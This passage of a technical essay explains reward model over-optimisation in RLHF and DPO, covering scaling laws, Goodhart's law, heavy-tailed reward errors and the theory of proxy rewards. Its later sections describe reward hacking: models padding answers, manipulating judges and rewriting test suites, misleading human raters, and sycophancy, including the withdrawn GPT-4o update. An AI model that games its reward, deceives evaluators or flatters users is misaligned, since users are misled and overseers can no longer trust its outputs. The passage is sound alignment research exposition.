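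With ten of the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak reward (R²), compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. This is good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but the exact formula is uncertain because a curve based on log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%. Over this range √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 and is nearly a straight-line function of log M, so the two are hard to tell apart. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the 0.6-billion-parameter results slightly better. For the larger proxies without label noise, statistical tests favoured √(log M).

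The experiment also differs from RLHF as developers practise it. The researchers trained no policies and had no humans judge the answers. They used best-of-n, which at 8,192 samples reaches only about 8 nats of KL divergence, and a method that reweights the same samples to approximate the result of reinforcement learning. PPO can train a policy to often give answers that would almost never appear among 8,192 samples, and a reward model may fail on those answers no matter how many ordinary ones it was trained on.

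### Fresh labels and the k-round prediction

Those comparisons were all between answers from the starting policy. Developers can instead pause training, have people compare the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. This is called iterated RLHF. Bai and colleagues used it at Anthropic because their reward models were unreliable for high-scoring answers, which were scarce in the original data.

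Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict how much this should help. Suppose that a policy travels a total distance d, the square root of its KL, in k equal rounds with a new reward model for each. They assumed that α_RL and β_RL stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round covers d/k, so it gains

$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

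Multiplying by k and expanding the logarithm gives the total:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d) + \beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$$

The last term, β_RL d log k, is the benefit of relabelling. Relabelling helps because the loss from over-optimisation builds up with distance from the latest reward model's starting point, and each new round resets that distance to zero.

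With the illustrative coefficients used earlier, α_RL = 0.45 and β_RL = 0.15, a single round peaks at d ≈ 7.4 with a gain of 1.11. Splitting the same distance into four rounds would raise the gain to 2.64. The policy could also go further because, under the formula, k rounds peak at k times the distance with k times the gain. Four rounds could therefore gain 4.43 in total, and a hundred rounds could gain a hundred times as much as one.

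Gao and colleagues warned that the prediction of unlimited gains must fail beyond some number of rounds. They also warned that their formula probably breaks down over very short distances, where its unrealistically steep start produces that prediction. They left it to others to test whether the two assumptions hold.

### What happened over four rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports an experiment with fresh labels, which came from a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model instead of people. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and a new proxy trained on the results. The policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty of 0.0001. The researchers repeated most versions of the experiment with eight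 random seeds and measured gold reward on 2,000 unseen instructions.

After one round, the policies over-optimised badly, and their gold reward fell below zero beyond a KL of about 200 nats. With the policy restarted from the SFT model in every round, the gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive even at high KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

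Iterated RLHF changes both the amount of data and where it comes from, and the experiment partly separates their effects. In one version, each new proxy trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons. This version still did far better in the fourth round than in the first, so comparing more recent answers seems to help even without more data per proxy. It had only four seeds, but another version that sampled a fixed amount of data from all the rounds gave similar results. Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, probably in large part because those proxies had four times as much data by the fourth round.

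The first-round proxies were also very weak. They were trained on about 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than roughly 2,000. A developer who starts with hundreds of thousands of comparisons might gain less from each new round.

The results support the idea behind the k-round formula more than the formula itself. The formula adds up the distances from each round, which fits a policy that starts each round where it ended the last. Policies trained this way, using data sampled from all the rounds, had the worst results of any version. The policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had made its answers less varied, so the new reward model had less to learn from. The formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that every round starts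 with the same potential for improvement.

The researchers also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies. Results improved steadily on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover. Restarting from the SFT model was the safest option, though it discards what earlier policies learned and so limits how far the process can go. The experiment didn't test continuing from an earlier policy that had stopped before its peak, because every round ran for the full 6,000 steps. The results therefore don't rule out that approach, which is the case where the k-round formula would be most plausible.

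### Why DPO still has a reward

It might seem that without a separate reward model there is nothing to over-optimise. But DPO's derivation begins with the same objective as RLHF. For any reward r, the policy that best meets that objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranged, this becomes

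$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two rewards. DPO puts the remaining term into the reward-model loss and adjusts the policy to reduce that loss. The policy's probabilities therefore define a reward, called the implicit reward.

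For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has made a preferred list of career ideas 20 times as probable as under the reference policy, and a rejected list half as probable. Leaving out the shared term, their implicit rewards are 0.30 and −0.07. The policy therefore implies a probability of 0.59 that a labeller will prefer the first list.

The implicit reward, like a separate reward model, is learned from a limited set of comparisons and can be wrong about answers outside them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a prompt that has only three possible answers. Two labellers disagree about whether A or B is better, and nobody judges C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them the same probability as each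 other. A policy that gives nearly all its probability to C and splits the rest evenly between A and B therefore has the same loss as one that never chooses C. Because the loss contains no term for C, the data do not stop the policy from drifting towards it.

In ordinary RLHF, a policy that drifted towards C would start to produce it during training. The reward model would then score C, though perhaps wrongly, and the KL penalty would penalise the drift. DPO lacks these checks because it trains on a fixed set of pairs and never samples from the policy.

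### How far DPO can go before quality falls

Rafailov and colleagues looked for over-optimisation in DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use the same implicit reward with different loss functions. After SFT, they trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass through 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. They describe a low β as a large KL budget. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 unseen posts with summaries from the dataset. The researchers looked for a fall in the models' win rate as KL increased, because they had no separate proxy reward to track.

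For all three methods, win rates rose with KL, peaked and then fell. Models with large KL budgets often did best after a quarter of the pass, then got worse as their KL kept rising. They had trained on about 23,000 comparisons by then, each only once, so repeated training on the same pairs can't explain the decline. The researchers saw similar trends with a different 2-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

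The smallest model drifted furthest and started to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no over-optimisation when trained with IPO, whose loss discourages very large differences between the preferred and rejected answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* takes these results to suggest that over-optimisation is intrinsic to learning from preferences. They do show that removing the separate reward model doesn't reliably prevent over-optimisation, but the IPO result suggests that a policy can sometimes finish training without a visible decline.

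Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates surprisingly well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, did about equally well. The data therefore show the rise and fall, but not which formula describes it. They also don't show whether direct methods over-optimise more or less than PPO, because Rafailov and colleagues compared the direct methods only with one another.

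Answer length was a plausible cause of the decline in win rate, because DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for longer answers in its data. Adding a length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training changed how win rate varied with KL, but the decline remained and may have worsened. With small KL budgets, the corrected model also had lower win rates than the uncorrected one.

The usual training statistics were little help in detecting over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, a model's win rate was almost unrelated to how accurately its implicit reward picked the preferred summary. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models were better at both. The training loss was no more useful. The probability of the preferred answers fell while win rates were improving and kept falling as they later declined, so a fall does not by itself show that DPO has gone wrong. A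 developer who wants to stop training when the win rate peaks has to judge the model's answers during training.

### Fresh answers without a fresh judge

Online DPO addresses one of these weaknesses by drawing new pairs of answers from the current policy at every step. People can't label pairs that quickly, so a model usually does it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested this on short stories. The judge models had trained on about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, labelled by a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. They stayed fixed while the policies trained, so they never learned from the policies' new answers.

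In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained against a judge of the same size that reasoned before giving its verdict. The policy's Elo rating from the gold judge peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 502 by step 460, while its rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 over the same steps. The two scales aren't comparable, but the differences within each imply that the later policy's story would beat the earlier policy's about 72% of the time under the training judge and about 15% of the time under the gold judge. New answers alone didn't prevent over-optimisation in this run, which lacked the new gold-standard labels that iterated RLHF also collects.

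Other runs held up much better. Judges that gave only a verdict usually produced higher-rated policies than judges that reasoned first. With one verdict-only judge, weaker constraints generally led to higher gold ratings, and the peak rose from under 400 at β = 0.1 to over 1,100 at β = 0.002. Over these fairly short runs, a tight constraint limited improvement more than it prevented harm.

Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but the policies they trained peaked lower in seven of eight matched comparisons. Training such a judge for longer could also improve its accuracy but worsen the resulting policy. A version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Reasoning may not be the cause of the lower peaks, because the two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods. The gold judge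 also gave verdicts without reasoning, and may have favoured policies trained by verdict-only judges. When a different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two groups of policies, it preferred the verdict-only group in 42, which is too close to half to confirm that group's advantage.

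## Why does the learned reward come apart from the real one?

Every reward model makes errors, so an answer can score highly because it is good or because the model scores it too high. Optimisation moves the policy towards both kinds of answer. The existence of errors doesn't by itself explain why quality rises and then falls, because their effect depends on how large they can get and whether they are worse for unusual or bad answers.

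The general principle is Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues later applied all four to reward models.

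### Regressional: noise in the scores

Regressional failure occurs because selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. For example, a labeller might click on the wrong answer by mistake, and the reward model might give a little extra credit to a phrase that happened to appear in it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable because no measure of a complicated goal is exact.

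In the simplest case, the proxy reward P is the gold reward G plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy reward p is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid P = p] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \big(p - \mathbb{E}[G] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction at the end is the share of the apparent gain that is real. For normal variables, the best prediction of G from P is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of P. Because the noise is independent of G, the covariance is Var(G). Gao and colleagues prove that the formula also holds approximately for noise that isn't normal but stays within narrow bounds.

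With equal variances, the share is one half. If both variances are 1 and both means are 0, the best of 16 answers has an average proxy reward of 2.50 and an average gold reward of 1.25. Choosing with a perfect reward model would give an average gold reward of 1.77. With 1,000 answers, the average proxy reward is 4.58 and the average gold reward is 2.29, so the gap is wider but the answers are also better.

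Noise of this kind can't make the gold reward fall, because the fraction of each gain that is real is always positive. Even if the noise had nine times the variance of the gold reward, that fraction would still be a tenth. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore have another cause or involve a different kind of noise.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality, but some dependence makes no difference to this conclusion. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, studied gold rewards and errors that are jointly normal with covariance c. For high thresholds m, they found

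$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid P > m] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(Z) + 2c}\; m$$

If the gold reward varies more than the error, the coefficient is positive and quality keeps rising. The proxy becomes less useful for telling the best-scoring answers apart, but Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the goal still improves. With larger errors the coefficient can be negative, and optimisation then lowers quality from the start. Quality does not peak in either case, because the relationship between proxy and gold reward is a straight line. For quality to rise and then fall, the relationship must differ between ordinary and extreme answers.

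### Extremal: answers unlike the training data

Extremal failure occurs when optimisation reaches answers for which the learned relationship no longer holds. Suppose x is the length of an answer in units of 500 words, and its quality is x − x²/4. The labellers have compared only answers of up to 100 words, where x is at most 0.2. At 100 words the quality is 0.19 and a straight line predicts 0.20, which fits the data almost perfectly, so the reward model learns that quality equals x.

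| Length in words | x | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,500 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 4 | 0.00 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 6 | −3.00 |

The slope of the quality curve is 1 − x/2, so quality peaks at x = 2 and falls back to zero at x = 4, while the proxy reward rises throughout. Gao and colleagues also use answer length as their example, and mention that in other experiments they saw optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

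Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of extremal failure "model insufficiency", because the learned relationship is too simple. More precise data on short answers could in principle reveal the curve. They contrast it with a change of regime, in which the relationship itself is different outside the observed range. For example, answers with more references may be better as long as the policy knows of real ones, and worse once it has to invent them. No number of comparisons between answers with a few real references can reveal this.

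The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, the square root of KL. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between its slope and the coefficient α in their formulas to noise, which is regressional failure, and the fall in gold reward governed by β mostly to extremal failure. In the length example, if length grows in proportion to d, so that x = d, the gold reward is d(1 − d/4), which is their best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 1/4.

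This interpretation explains why β falls as reward models get larger, since a larger model may extrapolate better. It also implies that fresh labels won't recover what is lost to noise, because they affect only the β term in the k-round formula. But Gao and colleagues inferred the two causes from the shape of the curves and didn't measure them separately. Their simulated labels also contained no random mistakes, so any noise must have come from the reward models' limited data and capacity.

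### Causal and adversarial failure

Causal failure occurs when the policy changes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length. A policy can then earn a higher score by padding its answers without adding information. This can happen even when the answers aren't unusually long. Gao and colleagues expect causal failure to look like noise in their experiments, because part of each gain in the reward model's score reflects no gain in quality.

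Causal failure may be worse with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. When the SFT model writes a long answer, it is probably long because it contains more useful content, so it is reasonable for best-of-n to choose it. Reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes, and can make its answers longer whether or not they contain more useful content.

Adversarial failure occurs when an agent with different goals exploits the measure. In preference training, that agent could be a labeller who votes for answers that promote a product, or a policy that manipulates the model judging it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their scaling laws might break down for stronger models. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists manipulating judges and rewriting test suites among the ways models now exploit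 their rewards.

The survey traces many such failures to compression. People care about truth, tone, safety and much else, but a reward model reduces all this to one number, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a convincing fabrication, can receive the same score. The policy will then tend towards whichever is easier to produce. This explains why errors exist, but not when they will outweigh the gains.

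### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The noise formula assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. They are much less rare when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error greater than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy.

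For example, suppose the error under the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³. It then exceeds 10,000 once in a trillion answers. A new policy could give such answers once in a thousand and otherwise behave as before. This raises the average proxy reward by at least 10, and the KL divergence is only about

$$0.001 \times \log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

If the probability were e⁻ᵗ, which isn't heavy-tailed, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Under the heavy tail, the policy can raise the average proxy reward by at least as much with only 0.0003 nats, by giving answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times. In general, the policy can raise the chance of an error above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average proxy reward, and the KL divergence this requires shrinks to zero as t grows.

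If the gold reward has light tails, it can barely change at such a small KL. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although it means only that the policy is no better than the reference policy.

RLHF fits the theorem's assumptions about text generation, because each token extends the text and the score depends only on the finished answer. The theorem also doesn't require errors to be independent of quality. However, it shows only that such policies exist. Training may never sample an answer that occurs once in a trillion, and Kwa and colleagues think KL and proxy reward are more likely to grow together.

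It is also doubtful that current reward models have heavy-tailed scores. The scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed, because there are only finitely many answers of limited length, but they could still look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 texts from a chat model, but ambiguous on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The smaller model's scores on the random sequences were roughly normal.

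They then searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is evidence against the kind of easy exploit described in the theorem. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too. Other rewards could be heavy-tailed, as a trading agent's profits probably would be.

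### Why light-tailed errors can still do harm

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed towards zero, provided that the gold reward has no upper limit and that it and the error are independent and light-tailed. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

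In one example, errors average zero at every level of quality. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to an answer in that range with a large error, so the average quality of answers selected for such scores is no higher than 1.

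If the errors affect poor answers instead, the familiar rise and fall appears. When only answers between −2 and −1 have errors, again with a standard deviation of 2, selection has the following effect.

| Minimum proxy reward | Average quality of selected answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 2, most of the selected answers are good. At 4, excellent answers are so rare that poor ones with large scoring errors outnumber them. This happens even though no single error is implausibly large and the reward model is correct on average at every level of quality.

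*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Heavy-tailed errors in the learned reward can cause the weak form even when they are independent of the answers' true quality. Kwa and colleagues modelled optimisation as selecting answers above a rising threshold, and found that average quality returned to where it began. The result can be worse when the errors depend on quality. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, heavy-tailed errors are largest for the worst answers, and selection drives quality to its minimum.

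Assuming independence and normality makes these problems tractable, but real reward models probably violate both assumptions, and researchers know little about how the models' errors vary with quality. That relationship matters more than the overall error rate, since in the last example selection makes answers worse only at high thresholds.

### Unhackable and correlated proxies

An imperfect proxy would still be safe to optimise if no change of policy could raise its average while lowering the average gold reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. They prove that, across all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the gold reward or one of the two rewards is constant.

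A proxy reward can rank individual answers correctly and still give a worse policy a higher average score. Suppose three answers have gold rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0. A policy that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both rewards. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 1.5 on the proxy reward but only 1 on the gold reward.

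The proof relies on average reward being a weighted sum, with the policy's probabilities as weights. Unless the average learned and real rewards always move together, some shift in probability raises one and lowers the other. The assumptions suit RLHF well, because language models sample their words at random and training adjusts the probabilities gradually. But the theorem doesn't show that training will make a harmful shift, or that the loss will be large. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. Some imperfect proxies are unhackable when the choice is limited to a fixed, finite set of policies, such as a few saved versions of a model.

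*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a more realistic standard, in which the proxy only has to correlate positively with the gold reward on the behaviour of a base policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower gold reward than the base policy. A reward model trained on the SFT model's answers meets the correlation condition if it generalises to new answers from the same model. The threshold for hacking is stricter than for over-optimisation, since a policy can be trained well past its peak gold reward and still be better than the SFT model.

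A proxy reward can correlate very highly with the gold reward and still be badly wrong on rare answers. Suppose the two rewards are identical, with a standard deviation of 1, for all but one in 10,000 of the SFT model's answers. The rest have a proxy reward of 10 and a gold reward of −10. The correlation is still about 0.98, and a test on a few hundred answers would probably include none of the bad ones. But a policy that gives only the bad answers has the highest proxy reward, and its KL from the SFT model is only 9.2 nats.

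Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty for moving away from the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in gold reward, and that the penalty must be stronger when the correlation between the learned and gold rewards is weaker. This is difficult to apply in practice because developers can estimate the correlation only from noisy human judgements.

### How much information would a safe objective need?

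Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that fully optimises a fixed proxy based on outcomes. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v. This threshold lies between what the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary objective and what it would achieve by acting without any knowledge of the world. To stay above v, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

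$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{v_0} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-v_0}\right]$$

Here v₀ is slightly above the average result of optimising an arbitrary objective, and p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. The bracketed term reflects the information needed to identify a safe outcome. Because the agent may be unable to reach a given outcome, the proxy must also identify alternatives, and dividing by p accounts for these.

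With illustrative values of v = 0.5 and v₀ = 0.01, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The InstructGPT rankings covered 33,000 prompts, and ranking nine answers to a prompt gives 18.5 bits, so they contained at most about 600,000 bits. But a reward model also learns something about what people value from pretraining. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent that manages software might need millions or billions of terabytes, but these are rough guesses.

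Ordinary RLHF doesn't meet several of the theorem's assumptions:

- The theorem treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, but similar answers usually have similar quality, which is why reward models can generalise at all. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays large if similar outcomes are about equally hard to reach.
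- The agent must optimise the proxy fully. KL penalties, early stopping and the limits of training all prevent this.
- The proxy must stay fixed, whereas iterated RLHF updates it.

The bound is also weak for a single chatbot reply. If the outcome is just the text of that reply, the policy can produce any outcome, so p is 1 and the bound is only a few bits. The bound becomes demanding when outcomes include things the policy can't control, such as later requests or the behaviour of other software. The theorem is therefore more relevant to agents that act over long periods, though Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it applies to a system that stops training early and then runs with fixed parameters.

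They also prove that limited optimisation can be useful even when the proxy carries very little information. If some of the best uninformed policies are in fact better than others, then for any positive amount of information there is a proxy that, optimised to the right level, does better than acting without knowledge. This is consistent with the early rise in the measured curves, but the theorem doesn't establish how much optimisation is safe for a given reward model.

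## What does the exploitation look like in the answers people read?

The answers are usually longer, more agreeable or more persuasive without being better. The reward model may give a high score to an answer its labellers would reject. It may also predict the labellers' judgement correctly when they are mistaken, in which case a person checking the answer would approve it too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards. The training reward is the score RLHF raises, the human reward is the rating a person gives in limited time, and the oracle reward measures what developers want, such as a correct answer. A program with a bug that reviewers tend to miss has a high human reward and a low oracle reward. More ratings from the same reviewers won't fix this mismatch, because a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly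 would also score the program highly.

Simulations like Gao and colleagues' capture only the mispredictions, because the gold model that labels the training pairs also judges the results.

Labels may also not reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot based on how the question is asked. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority judgement of harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. It is hard to say what a reward model should predict for such prompts.

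### Longer answers

PPO tends to make answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's reward gain came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT questions with human labels, technical questions from Stack Exchange with labels derived from upvotes, and RLCD, a set of conversations with machine-generated preferences.

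To separate length from everything else, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average rewards of SFT and PPO answers within each band. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the gain that length doesn't explain. They also ran PPO with no reward model at all, using a score that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length L:

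$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

They set L at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models then compared the resulting answers with the SFT model's.

| Dataset | Mean length in tokens, SFT → PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT, learned reward | Win rate over SFT, length-only reward |
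|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few SFT and PPO answers to the WebGPT questions were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, length still explained most of the gain, leaving 15% unexplained for WebGPT and 19% for RLCD. Stack Exchange answers were already near the length limit before PPO, so there was less to gain from lengthening them.

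The length-only results are more surprising, since that reward contains no information about content. Simulated annotators' preference for long answers may explain part of the improvement, but it can't explain all of it. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more description. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. A win over the SFT model is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned anything specific from its reward model.

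Most of this preference for length looks like misprediction by the reward model. The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Part of that correlation reflects real information in the longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that an ordinary reward model's scores level off beyond roughly 100 tokens, which fits the idea that extra words add less and less information.

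Some recent reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong solution with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model picked the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length, picked it less often when it was padded. A policy trained against one of these newer models could earn more reward by shortening its answers, even if that made them less accurate.

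### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem even though they could name the right poet when asked. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

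The researchers tested whether human preferences encourage this, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the labellers' choices from those features. The regression was right on 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. The labellers also favoured truthful answers.

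This result is harder to interpret because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the same Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so it depends a good deal on the choice of labellers and instructions.

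Even a slight lean in the labels can have a large effect once a policy optimises for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out from the formula for the optimal RLHF policy. In the simplest case, a fraction p of the SFT model's answers agree with a user's false belief, and every agreeing answer scores δ more than every correcting one. The new fraction p′ then satisfies

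$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose labellers choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model δ is then log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2, and with β at 0.1 the odds of agreement rise more than sevenfold. A model that agreed 30% of the time would now agree 76% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 7%. A model that seldom gives in to begin with has much less sycophancy to amplify.

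When scores vary within each group, agreement increases if the average of e^(r/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Under light optimisation this amounts to comparing average rewards, but under heavy optimisation a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average.

Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against the reward model used to train Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 samples reduced two kinds of sycophancy, one of which was repeating users' mistakes about poems. But during reinforcement learning, both that repetition and biased feedback increased. Some of the sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning started.

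The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and paired corrections with persuasive answers that endorsed the user's error. The reward model scored the endorsement above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions it lost 45% of the time. The test was severe, because each endorsement was the one a related reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable at choosing the truth as the misconceptions got harder, so labellers' mistakes were part of the problem.

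### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

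OpenAI believed that the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had combined with other changes, including better use of the assistant's memory of past conversations and fresher data, to weaken the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and gave no results for a version trained without the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

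None of OpenAI's release evaluations measured sycophancy, so they gave good results despite the problem. Expert testers had doubts, mostly about tone and style, but the company gave more weight to a favourable trial with a small number of users.

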